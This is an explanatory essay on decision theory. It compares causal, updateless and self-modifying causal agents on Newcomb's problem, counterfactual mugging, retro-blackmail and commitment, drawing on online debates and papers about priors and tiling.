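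1,000,000p − 1,000p − 1,000q > 0,

or q < 999p. This is the same threshold that came from comparing the two policies in advance. At even odds each position has a credence of 1/3, and one-boxing is ahead by about $333,000.

An agent that thinks it may be the simulation can't rule out the anti-Newcomb game when it sees the boxes, as an agent that assumed it was the real player could, because the anti-Newcomb host would show its simulation the same boxes. Its posterior probability for that game is q / (2p + q), which again depends on the ratio that conditioning had removed. The agent now one-boxes when a UDT agent would, but it also needs the prior that dankane said nobody knows how to set. It therefore loses the advantage dankane claimed for CDT, which was being able to ignore the other game.

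The match with UDT depends on both predictors running simulations. If the anti-Newcomb host relied on a personality test instead, an agent in front of the boxes could again rule out that game. It would then one-box regardless of q, even though one-boxing is the worse policy when q exceeds 999p.

Counterfactual mugging works out the same way. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent only after the coin lands on the winning side, and falsely tells the simulation that it has lost. An agent that hears it has lost then gives equal credence to being the real loser, who would pay $100, and to being a simulation whose payment would earn the real agent $10,000. By these credences, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss, so the agent pays. If the coin is unfair, the agent still pays exactly when a UDT agent would. Its posterior over the coin is a delta function only if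 it believes what it is told about the toss.

### Whether to suspect a simulation

All of this assumes that the agent has reason to think it may be a simulation. Aaronson argues that it does, because predicting the choice reliably is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about you. For instance, you might count the letters in some names you remember from summer camp and take one box if the total is odd. A predictor who never fails must follow thoughts like these, and Aaronson counts anything that can do so as another copy of you.

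A commenter replied that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. The commenter added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would just have to check whether the player knew and accepted it.

Neal accepts the simulation argument only for predictors who are almost perfect. He describes a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor reaches 80% accuracy, perhaps by using church membership lists or bowling scores. This predictor doesn't simulate anyone, just as one who read the player's DNA wouldn't, and Neal thinks the player should take both boxes.

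The objection holds only if the agent is very sure that the predictor doesn't fill the box according to a simulation. Under thirding, one-boxing has the higher expected utility if the chance that it does is more than one in a thousand. So the objection is strong when the agent knows how the predictor works, but weak when it knows only that the predictor is nearly always right.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, because whatever acts exactly as the agent does may count as a copy of it. This is harder to accept. Dorothea has no evidence that she is Theodora, and the theory allows infinitely many sets of weights, so 5/6 is only one of the credences she could have had. The weights must also meet a condition that makes the optimal policy ratifiable, so someone who doubts that policy has little independent reason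 to adopt them.

A simulation might also not be conscious. Neal assumes a functionalist view, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person's thoughts is conscious. If that is wrong, an agent that knows it is conscious also knows that it is not the simulation, and Neal would treat the predictor like the one in the town.

Even a conscious simulation might not care about the real player's money, since the predictor will presumably switch it off soon. An agent that would be indifferent in that case should choose as if it were the real player, so under CDT it takes both boxes. In the comments under his post, Aaronson assumes that the simulation's goal is to maximise what the real player earns. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because who a person is changes from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their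 own future either. If the agent gives equal credence to being the simulation and being the real player, one-boxing has the higher expected utility as long as the simulation values the real player's money more than a thousandth as much as it would value its own.

Choosing thirding over halfing also needs a defence. If the only argument for thirding is that it leads a CDT agent to the ex ante optimal policy, causal decision theorists who deny that the agent should follow that policy won't be persuaded. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* allows that a different natural class of games might favour halfing.

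In the 2014 games, a halfer who sees the boxes leaves the odds between the games at p to q, then splits the probability of Newcomb's problem equally between being the real player and being the simulation. This agent one-boxes only when q is below 499.5p. If Newcomb's predictor ran nine simulations and followed one of them at random, the halfer's threshold would drop to 99.9p, while the thirder's would stay at 999p.

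## How a causal agent wins by changing itself beforehand

A CDT agent can also do well against predictors by acting early, even if it doesn't suspect that it is a simulation. In the comments on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares offered a bet in which you write a program that outputs either "give" or "keep". He plays the program against itself in the token game and pays you what one of the two instances wins. A CDT agent would pay $150 to play, because its choice of program causes both moves. A program that gives earns $200 and one that keeps earns $100, so the agent writes one that gives and ends up $50 ahead. The same agent would keep its token if it played the game directly against its own copy.

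An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure can use this difference. The 2014 commenters called such an agent self-modifying CDT, or SMCDT.

### Comparing programs at time t

Suppose a CDT agent gets one chance, at time t, to replace the program it runs. Choosing a program is an act like any other, so the agent evaluates it by its effects:

1. It lists the programs it could run from now on.
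2. For each one, it works out what installing that program would cause. This includes the agent's own later acts and whatever other people do after reading the new code.
3. It averages the payoffs using its beliefs at t, and installs the program with the highest expected utility.

If Newcomb's predictor will read the agent's code next week, the program the agent installs now affects the prediction. Installing a one-boxing program leads to $1,000,000 and installing a two-boxing program leads to $1,000, so CDT recommends the one-boxing program. If the predictor read the code last week, no program the agent installs now can change the contents of the box, and a two-boxing program earns $1,000 more. The best program by CDT's standards therefore takes one box when the prediction depends on the change at t and both boxes when it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein state the general rule that a CDT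 agent should become one that will always do what would have been best according to the causal model it had at t.

What a prediction depends on matters more than when it is made. A predictor who fills the box next week using a scan from last week counts as an earlier predictor, because the agent's change at t can't affect the scan.

Such a predictor might still foresee the change. One commenter on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* pointed out that a predictor with the old code will put the million in the box if it can prove that the agent will rewrite itself and then take one box. So an agent that switched to one-boxing against every predictor would get the million here too. The CDT agent doesn't make that switch, because at t it treats the old scan, and everything the predictor concluded from it, as settled. It installs a program that takes both boxes from this predictor, who foresees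 this and leaves the box empty.

Evidence the agent already has limits it in a similar way. If it hears about counterfactual mugging in time, it installs a program that pays, but if it first hears about the game after losing the toss, it installs nothing. A LessWrong commenter noted in 2013 that a CDT agent can change itself to stop updating but has no motive to "un-update", that is, to give weight back to possibilities it had already ruled out by t.

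Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an agent has two chances to rewrite itself before playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1 the agent installs a program that cooperates, since the copy will inherit it and each will get 2. If it hasn't made this change by time 3, it declines to make it then. Each copy now treats the other's program as independent of its own, so it expects switching to cooperation to lower its payoff by 1 whatever the other does. The agent has the same goals at both times, but at time 3 it no longer counts the copy's behaviour among the effects of its choice.

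### What the change is worth

Suppose a two-boxing agent assigns probability p = 1% to facing Newcomb's problem and q = 5% to facing the anti-Newcomb game. Changing itself costs $2,000, and both predictions will be based on its code after the change.

| | Probability | Effect of switching to one-boxing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1% | +$999,000 | +$9,990 |
| Anti-Newcomb game | 5% | −$1,000 | −$50 |
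| Total before cost | | | +$9,940 |

The agent expects to gain $7,940 after the cost, so it makes the change. A UDT agent with these beliefs also one-boxes, because 5 is far below the threshold of 999.

Because changing itself costs $2,000, the SMCDT agent needs to know how likely the games are in absolute terms, while the UDT agent needs only the ratio of q to p. At odds of five to one, the change is worth $994,000 × p, which exceeds the cost only if p is above about 0.2%. If both games were ten times rarer, the change would be worth $994 and the SMCDT agent would not make it. A UDT agent one-boxes however rare the games are, because it pays no fee.

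If Newcomb's predictor has already made its prediction, the agent can no longer gain the $9,990. A one-boxing program would then lose an average of $10 in Newcomb's problem and still lose $50 in the anti-Newcomb game, so the agent would refuse the program even if it were free.

Mistaken beliefs can also prevent the change. Suppose the true probabilities of Newcomb's problem and the anti-Newcomb game are 1% and 5%, but the agent believes they are 0.01% and 20%, so it thinks the anti-Newcomb game is 2,000 times as likely. It values the change at $99.90 − $200, or about −$100, so it keeps two-boxing and gives up $7,940 on average.

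dankane accepted that self-modification depends on such beliefs. A CDT agent changes itself, on this account, because it has evidence that situations rewarding the change will come up more often than situations punishing it. But these are the frequencies that dankane said nobody knows how to determine for a UDT agent. The SMCDT agent takes them from its posterior at t, which then serves as the prior for every game that comes later. It may have learned a good deal about the games by then, and this is a real benefit of choosing its program late. The price is that it can't influence any prediction made in the meantime.

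The agent also has to prepare for games it hasn't met. nshepperd said people developed UDT partly because an agent may not be able to work out beforehand the best decision for every scenario it can imagine. dankane replied that UDT has the same difficulty, because it can't settle Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging separately when someone might reward a particular combination of answers. nshepperd answered that a UDT agent can wait until it faces a situation and then prove only what the best strategy does there, and that it can ignore people who reward odd combinations because they are too rare to matter.

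This gives UDT little advantage, because an SMCDT agent can put off the work too. It can install the rule that Soares and Fallenstein describe instead of a list of answers, and work out what the rule requires when a game arrives.

### When the agent can't get there first

Some predictions are made before an agent has any chance to change itself. Suppose a predictor reads people's DNA at birth and forecasts whether they will take one box at the age of forty. Any change a person makes comes after the forecast and can't affect it, so a CDT agent never installs a one-boxing program for this predictor.

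Whether that is a mistake depends on how the forecast works. Suppose a gene inclines people to take both boxes, but carriers can overcome the inclination if they try. A carrier who resolves to take one box finds it empty and loses $1,000. Sjölander would agree with CDT here, since teaching adults to one-box can't change what the predictor wrote down when they were born. But suppose instead that DNA determines everything, including whether a person will later read about Newcomb's problem and resolve to take one box. Then everyone who makes the resolution finds the million. A CDT agent doesn't make the resolution in either case, because the resolution doesn't cause the forecast. A UDT agent resolves to one-box only if it thinks the forecast tracks the conclusion it will reach.

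Even a prediction made after the agent changes itself may not depend on what the agent changed. dankane imagines a man who would bring down an aeroplane given the chance, so airport security never lets him board. He wants to bind himself to leave certain flights alone so that he can travel on them. This works if the guards can detect what he would do on the plane, but not if they are detecting his nervousness under questioning or his wish to do harm, because he would still have both.

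The same goes for looking trustworthy. dankane suggests that other people may judge our trustworthiness from things we say, and that what we say reflects whether we value trustworthiness. Someone who doesn't value it would then have to change their values to look trustworthy. They would gain nothing by adopting a decision theory under which they keep promises, because what they say would still reflect their old values.

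### Retro-blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a CDT agent turns down a chance to protect itself, but they start with ordinary blackmail, where it takes the chance. A researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost the researcher and a wealthy trading program $150 million each unless the program pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher can predict the program's behavior from its source code and releases the virus only when confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT program pays because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if the program can rewrite itself before the researcher gets its code, it makes itself refuse to pay, and the researcher leaves it alone.

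In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original code, and the program knows this. Before the researcher decides what to do, the program can still install a patch that makes it refuse. The researcher knows about this opportunity and uses the original code to predict whether the program will take it.

| The researcher predicts that the program will | Program installs the patch | Program declines the patch |
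|---|---|---|
| Install the patch and refuse | No virus: loses $0 | No virus: loses $0 |
| Decline the patch and pay | Virus: loses $150 million | Virus: loses $100 million |

A CDT program holds the prediction fixed, so it compares the two columns one row at a time. The patch makes no difference in the upper row and costs $50 million in the lower one. If the program's credence in the lower row is r, it expects the patch to cost r × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that r could consistently be 1, in which case the program would pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the patch. The researcher foresees that the program will decline the patch, and collects $100 million.

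If the predictor is accurate, the program will end up either at the top left of the table, losing nothing, or at the bottom right, losing $100 million. A program that treats its own decision and the predicted one as a single decision compares those two cells and installs the patch.

An earlier chance to install the patch would not help the CDT program, because the researcher works from its original code, which the program cannot affect once it is running. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a version of CDT that chooses policies instead of acts refuses ordinary blackmail but still pays in retro-blackmail, for the same reason that it keeps its token when it plays against a copy.

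The result holds only if the researcher never looks at the program's current code. If the researcher checked the code before releasing the virus, the patch would causally prevent the blackmail, so CDT would recommend it.

dankane was not troubled by this kind of case. Someone who gets hold of an SMCDT agent's original code, dankane wrote, can only laugh at it for having started out with code that the scenario punishes. UDT seemed easier to manipulate. You tell the agent that you will simulate it and punish the real one if the simulation misbehaves. A UDT agent then does as you want, while a CDT agent carries on as before.

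one_forward replied that the CDT agent also gets punished. If obeying costs $10 and the punishment costs $1,000, the UDT agent loses $10 and the CDT agent loses $1,000. If the punishment were cheaper than obeying, the UDT agent wouldn't obey either. And if it knows that blackmailers threaten only those who pay, it won't pay.

That last condition may not hold. dankane pointed out that blackmailers who expect refusals could make their threats anyway, and that people who spread ransomware often can't tell in advance who will pay. A commenter called pengvado answered that threatening everyone works only if enough victims give in, and that in a population that mostly refuses, the extortioner starts a war and loses it. dankane said the same happens to someone who always refuses in a population that always carries out its threats.

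So whether to refuse blackmail depends on a prior, as one-boxing does in the 2014 games. With Soares and Fallenstein's figures, refusing saves $100 million for each blackmailer it would deter and costs an extra $50 million for each one who would release the virus anyway. Refusing is better as long as the blackmailers it wouldn't deter are less than twice as common as those it would.

### Whether wanting to change counts against CDT

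Causal decision theorists can accept that a CDT agent would pay to become a one-boxer but deny that this shows anything wrong with two-boxing. Soares and Fallenstein cite the philosopher Simon Burgess on paying for the chance to commit oneself. Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. He says you should commit yourself to one-boxing before the predictor has gathered its information, because that can still affect what goes into the opaque box, but take both boxes afterwards.

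James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), illustrates this with a two-boxer named Rachel. A rich one-boxer asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel admits that she would like to have been someone the predictor expected to take one box, since she would then have found a million dollars there. But she was never offered the million, and given the options she had, she was right to take the extra $1,000.

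It can be rational to want to become irrational. If an eccentric offered a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that 2 + 2 = 5, a sensible person might look for a way to acquire the belief, even though it would still be false.

Schwarz considers what this means for dynamic consistency, the expectation that a rational agent will carry out a plan it could rationally have chosen. This expectation normally assumes that being able to choose a plan doesn't affect which options the agent gets, but a predictor can make that assumption false. Schwarz therefore suggests comparing plans by their expected utility, without imagining that the agent gets to pick one. Dynamic consistency would then require each act in the best plan to still be the best act once the agent has carried out the earlier ones.

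Yudkowsky and Soares reject the separation between good dispositions and rational acts. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which reviews their theory, explains that they judge whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent, and one-boxers do better.

In his answer to dankane, however, Soares objected to the result of the change rather than the change itself. He thought the result was both bad and much more stable than CDT. Retro-blackmail is meant to show this, and Rachel's answer doesn't easily apply to it, because she wanted to change when it was too late, while the trading program can still install the patch but would pay not to.

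A causal decision theorist can still defend the program, because with the prediction held fixed, the patch can only lose money. But this defence depends on holding the prediction fixed, and the two sides in Newcomb's problem disagree about whether to do that, so showing that CDT agents would change themselves doesn't settle the argument.

### The two claims of optimality

After conceding several points, dankane proposed a truce in the form of two claims:

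- UDT provably does best when its prior over possible worlds is right and the world can respond only to what the agent would do in various situations.
- SMCDT provably does best when it has an accurate posterior and the world can respond to its current program but not to the state it started in. It then instantly rewrites itself into whichever program performs best.

dankane saw no reason to think the conditions for UDT any more reasonable than those for SMCDT.

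The claim about UDT is nearly true by definition. If payoffs depend only on the agent's policy and the prior is correct, the policy that is best by the prior earns the most on average. But dankane soon produced an apparent counterexample. Suppose 99% of a population follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, and they play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs without knowing which theory their opponent follows. With the token game's payoffs, UDT agents give away their tokens, because 99% of their opponents will make the same choice, while CDT agents keep theirs.

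| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| UDT agent that gives | $198 |
| CDT agent that keeps | $298 |
| Every agent, if the UDT agents kept too | $100 |

The CDT agents earn $100 more, and the case involves no mind reading. one_forward thought this was a good example, but noted that a population of only CDT agents would do terribly. nshepperd compared the CDT agents to rocks, because a few freeloaders are just part of the environment, and the UDT agents still do better by giving than by keeping. If someone had created the CDT agents to exploit the UDT agents, the UDT agents would have a reason to stop giving. Dai added that a 2013 workshop had listed a version of the case as an open problem.

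Whether UDT is optimal here depends on which change one considers. If a single UDT agent malfunctioned and kept its token, it would gain $100, because the other agents would still give theirs. If UDT itself recommended keeping the token, all the agents would keep theirs, and each would lose $98. Under UDT, "if I kept my token" refers to the second change, so the claim that UDT is optimal holds only for people who already accept that reading of "if".

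dankane sharpened the point with an opponent that always gives, but whose code gets this answer by working out what UDT would do against it. A CDT agent keeps its token and collects $300. A UDT agent gives and gets $200. nshepperd thought it was right to, because if UDT kept, so would the opponent. dankane thought this beside the point, because the opponent is a fixed program that gives to everybody.

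The claim about SMCDT needs more conditions than dankane listed. The agent must be able to rewrite itself for free, which it can't do in the worked example. The condition that nobody has read the agent's initial state excludes the DNA predictor and the retro-blackmailer, but not a twin. Two SMCDT agents that start out identical in separate rooms both keep their tokens, because from their first moment neither can affect the other. The "accurate posterior" must also include accurate probabilities for games that haven't happened yet. For those games it is a prior, so the two claims require more similar beliefs than their wording suggests.

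dankane then offered a game that SMCDT was supposed to win. Someone clones the agent and paints one clone red and the other blue. The red clone receives $1,000,000 and the blue one has to pay $1,000,000. A UDT agent expects to get zero. An SMCDT agent rewrites itself before the cloning so that it wipes its own hard drive if it finds that it is blue, and goes back to normal if it is red. It therefore "never actually has to play blue".

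one_forward's answer was that this compares an agent that can modify itself with one that can't. Being able to rewrite oneself is clearly useful to an agent that has correct beliefs and acts first, but it is a separate matter from which decision theory to use. If a UDT agent had the same ability, "wipe yourself if you are blue" would be one of the policies it compared. The value of that policy depends on how we count the wiped clone. If it counts as zero, the average rises from $0 to $500,000. If its debt still counts, or if being wiped is as bad as the debt, the trick gains nothing. Any agent that can wipe itself faces the same sum.

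Later in the thread, dankane announced a half-joking conversion to a new theory, arguing that CDT wrongly assumes an agent's initial state is uncorrelated with the universe it finds itself in, and that UDT doesn't go far enough in correcting this. The new theory was defined as whichever one gives its followers the highest expected lifetime utility. Its followers provably do better than those of any other theory, but dankane had "absolutely no idea" what following it would involve. The joke applies to both earlier claims, since a theory defined as choosing the best policy or the best program must be optimal by its own standard.

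### Conditions for doing well and for staying the same

In a recent paper, Sjölander considers a policy-maker who picks one decision theory for everybody. The proofs assume that people have correct beliefs about the quantities they need to apply their theory, and that the theory affects their payoffs only through what they do. The second assumption would fail if, say, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

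Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that recommends the same act to everyone. The restriction matters because the best act can differ from person to person. If 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are worse off, CDT in Sjölander's sense uses population averages and so recommends smoking to everyone. Personal decision theory, in which each person maximises their own payoff, gives the right answer for everyone, and Sjölander proves that no theory does better.

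Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because a person's theory can affect the prediction and so the contents of the box. An SMCDT agent in such a world responds by changing its theory before the prediction. Sjölander's test is causal in the same way as an SMCDT agent's choice, because the policy-maker's intervention doesn't change any prediction made before it.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask which agents would keep their own design. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that knows about the problem in advance wants to change its decision theory.

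They prove that the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world is fair. A world is fair if the expected utility of a policy depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. A world where agents are punished for walking east is fair, because they can walk another way, but one where they are punished for being written in a particular programming language is not. The anti-Newcomb game is fair by this standard, but a prize for all CDT agents isn't.

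The proof compares any policy that involves self-modification with one that only fakes it. For example, a robot that plans to rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron and then behave as the rewired robot would have. The two policies look the same to everyone else, so in a fair world they have the same expected utility. The agent therefore gains nothing by really rewiring itself.

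Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that fixes its whole policy in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later version of itself to think something through. Dai's 2009 version is more realistic because it chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself and would then have a reason to become the repaired version. Demski and colleagues prove that it also does not modify itself if such failures don't arise. In their most detailed theorem, the agent need not know what it will do later, only the rule by which it will decide. But it must still estimate how good its later choice will be before knowing what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

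Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's relative of UDT, has the same flaw in its simpler form. A LessWrong comment, *In the authors’ preferred formalization of FDT, agents actually iterate over policies*, explains that choosing whole policies fixes the flaw in both theories.

The conditions differ from one result to the next:

| Result | What the agent must have right | What the world may respond to |
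|---|---|---|
| UDT earns the most (dankane) | Its prior over possible worlds | What the agent would do in any situation |
| SMCDT earns the most (dankane) | Its posterior when it rewrites itself | The agent's current program, but not its initial one |
| CDT beats any theory that prescribes one act for everybody (Sjölander) | The average effect of each act | The act alone |
| Policy-choosing UDT doesn't want to change (Demski and colleagues) | Nothing | How the agent ends up behaving in each situation |

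The last result doesn't require accurate beliefs, because the agent judges every change by its own prior. A UDT agent that wrongly thinks the anti-Newcomb game is 2,000 times as common as Newcomb's problem will two-box and see no reason to become an agent that one-boxes, so its decision theory can be stable even while the agent keeps losing money.

### Commitment instead of choice

Some of UDT's supporters propose to stop presenting it as a rival to CDT. On their view, decision theory is about which act is rational now, and theories like UDT are about how to bind your later self. You make one general commitment, as early as you can, to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. You then one-box, refuse blackmail and pay Omega, without having to believe that your choice affects the past or that paying is rational when you pay.

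Philosophers have studied related ideas for decades. *All of SMK's Comments + Replies* discusses the usual distinction between sophisticated agents, who plan backwards from what they expect their later selves to do, and resolute agents, who can commit to a policy and keep to it. SMK notes that writers sometimes use "resolute" to mean able to make a commitment in one's own mind, and sometimes to mean sensitive to the history that led up to a choice. The proposal needs the first ability, which people seem to have to some extent, as when someone decides in the evening to get up early and then does.

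The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case that severely tests such a commitment. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to pay for the right-hand box, and it makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion cases. Before the prediction, a policy of always taking the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time with a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of death, so it is worth adopting unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. But someone who has adopted this policy and then sees the bomb must take the left-hand box and die.

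Critics of UDT regard this as absurd. Calling the choice a commitment makes it easier to understand, since we know what it's like to keep a promise after the reason for making it has gone. But it doesn't reduce the harm to the person looking at the bomb.

The proposal also has to explain why a causal agent would make a general commitment, one that includes predictions it can no longer influence. By CDT's standards, a commitment is worth making only for predictions that it can still influence. Supporters answer that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting us in enough detail to distinguish those who will make the narrower commitment from those who will make the general one. That answer is reasonable for people, but not for a program whose original code someone has kept, because a predictor could use that code to work out which commitment the program would make.

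"Whatever it would have been best to commit yourself to" also leaves open when you are supposed to have made the commitment, and what you knew at the time. Someone who has just lost Omega's coin toss should pay if the imagined commitment was made before the toss, but keep the $100 if it was made a minute after.

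## Which prior an agent that does not update should use

A UDT agent can't decide how to act in Newcomb's problem until it has compared that game with others it might have faced instead. At the end of the 2014 exchange, dankane doubted that anyone could make this comparison between Newcomb's problem and the anti-Newcomb game, because both are so improbable. The agent needs only the ratio of their probabilities, but it still needs a way to determine that ratio.

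Under the Kolmogorov prior, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its weight, so a factor of 999 corresponds to about ten bits. Two-boxing is therefore the better policy only if worlds with an anti-Newcomb host have programs about ten bits shorter than worlds with a Newcomb predictor. That seems unlikely, since a program for the anti-Newcomb game has to specify Newcomb's problem as well. But a different programming language could shift the comparison by more than ten bits, so anyone who relies on this rough estimate also has to justify their choice of language.

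### Neglecting rare possibilities

nshepperd had already argued that a UDT agent can ignore people who reward odd combinations of answers, because they are so rare. But whether an agent can ignore a rare possibility also depends on what is at stake in it. Suppose a host fines anyone who would one-box in Newcomb's problem, and is a millionth as likely to turn up as Newcomb's predictor. One-boxing gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem, so the host changes the best policy only if the fine exceeds $999 billion. If nobody can fine the agent more than $1 billion, the agent can safely forget about this host. If there is no limit on fines, it can't.

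For every host who fines one-boxers, we can imagine another who fines two-boxers the same amount, but the two cancel exactly only if they are equally likely. Suppose each is about a millionth as likely as Newcomb's predictor and charges $100 trillion. If the host who fines one-boxers is just 1% more likely than the other, the difference in expected fines outweighs everything at stake in Newcomb's problem. Treating the two hosts as equally likely is itself a choice of prior, and it needs a defence like any other.

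Experience gives some reason to think that hosts who reward one-boxers are more likely than hosts who reward two-boxers. In the comments on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares argued that situations like Newcomb's problem arise whenever other people know something about how you make decisions. For example, people constantly judge one another's trustworthiness, and they have obvious reasons to reward those they expect to cooperate. It is harder to see why anyone would pay people for being two-boxers. dankane thought that a world that could read an agent's mind was unrealistic, but even someone who agrees can accept that the first kind of host is more likely.

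This argument relies on what we have learned about people. A UDT agent can use the argument only if its prior already includes that knowledge, or if the best policy under its prior is to respond to that knowledge. So the agent has to decide how much it should know before it fixes its prior.

### One initial prior

The simplest proposal is to use the credences the agent started with. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) develops such a theory in academic philosophy. It responds to a puzzle from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any single piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so under standard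 decision theory she takes every piece and ends up with −9.

Eve would do well if she could bind herself to stop after, say, a hundred pieces. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that her inability to bind herself is at fault, not the theory. Meacham replies that this shows only that she would do well in a different situation. A theory can do better in her actual situation by recommending the acts she would have wanted to bind herself to.

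"Committal decision theory" does this. It ranks complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy S is

ic(w₁ : S) × iu(w₁) + ic(w₂ : S) × iu(w₂) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the ways the world might be, iu gives the agent's initial utilities, and ic gives its initial credences on the supposition that it follows S. That supposition can be causal or evidential. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its current problem. What it has learned still affects its behaviour, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different current beliefs.

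Meacham gives three ways to understand "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but then an adult's choices might depend on what they believed as an infant. They could be the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, which brings back the dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, but that requires an account of what makes a subject ideal.

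A variant of the theory allows for an agent that doesn't know its initial credences. It evaluates each strategy by every prior the agent might have started with, and averages the results using the agent's current beliefs about which one it was. It also replaces initial utilities with current ones. Suppose an agent has just lost the toss in counterfactual mugging, and thinks it equally likely that it originally gave the winning side a probability of 1/2 or 1/200. The average is about 0.25, far above the threshold of 1/101, so the agent pays. This agent updates on evidence about its own prior, but not on the result of the toss.

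One can object that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current credences, not by credences it gave up long ago. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends. Someone who accepts committal decision theory thinks it is reasonable now to follow the initially best strategy. This reply answers the charge of incoherence but gives no reason to adopt the theory. To support adopting it, Meacham relies on its verdicts in particular cases.

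Some of those verdicts are unattractive. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going even though she believes she would then drink. An agent who follows the evidential version also leaves the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, which Meacham considers a drawback and UDT's supporters consider a success.

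An agent also can't use a fixed prior to assess a possibility it had never thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that the agent should then construct a new prior that includes the possibility, and judge its old commitments by that. Suppose an agent that knew only about Newcomb's problem committed to one-boxing, and then hears of the anti-Newcomb game. It asks what odds it should have given the two games if it had known about both, and switches to two-boxing if those odds favour the anti-Newcomb game by more than 999 to 1.

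This differs from conditioning on evidence. An agent that revises its prior in this way can face Newcomb's boxes and still give weight to the anti-Newcomb game. One co-author later added that philosophical reflection on how to set priors could be another reason to revise them. But the proposal has no rule as definite as conditioning for dividing credence among possibilities the agent has only just thought of.

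### Learning before fixing the policy

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), cited earlier under its subtitle, argues for letting the agent learn more than this. Demski begins with an endless counterfactual mugging, in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay.

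If the agent values every extra dollar equally, each week's payment, like the first, has an expected value of $4,950 under the original prior, so a UDT agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world it knew all along was not real. Demski expects that many readers who would pay once would lose patience by then, and that more would if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin.

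Demski later admitted that the example persuades few people who don't already share the intuition. One commenter pointed out that it is much the same as a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Dai was content for a UDT agent to keep paying.

Demski's other example, Lizard World, doesn't depend on impatience. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to a planet of lizards who admire agents that update. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would, including on Earth. Refusing Omega on Earth gives up $4,950 on average, so if the lizards pay more than that for refusing, a UDT agent on Earth refuses. It knows it isn't on the lizards' planet, but it still chooses its policy using the prior, which gives a 50% chance to the planet where that policy earns the reward.

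This prior is absurd at even odds, but lowering the probability doesn't remove the problem if the reward can grow. At one in a million, the lizards would have to pay about $5 billion. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. Demski concludes that UDT does not learn by default. People who say that UDT solves counterfactual mugging are assuming that the agent has somehow found out which problem it faces and that nothing else in its prior affects the answer.

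A commenter objected that Lizard World matters only if worlds that reward refusing outweigh worlds that punish it. Demski agreed that the original claim was too strong, but thought it unlikely that everything would cancel out. In many situations, other possibilities would probably influence a UDT agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own world would.

Dai questioned whether this problem was specific to UDT. A Bayesian who updates might start out convinced that a god who never otherwise intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Good priors would give such gods little weight, and presumably the lizards too. Leike and Hutter's harmful prior, which keeps an updating agent on a bad policy by making it expect hell if it deviates, supports Dai's point.

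Demski answered that UDT also has the apple and lizard problems, and that the lizard problem is harder to deal with. An updating agent can dismiss the lizards once it sees that it is on Earth, but a UDT agent has to rely entirely on its prior giving them too little weight to matter. There is some reason to hope that a simplicity prior would do so. A hypothesis about lizards who care specifically about Earth needs extra bits to pick Earth out. A hypothesis about lizards who care about behaviour in many worlds doesn't need those bits, but if utility is bounded, those lizards can offer less for behaviour in any one world. Demski noted an exception. If the lizards reward only agents that refuse in every world, one act on Earth could forfeit the entire reward.

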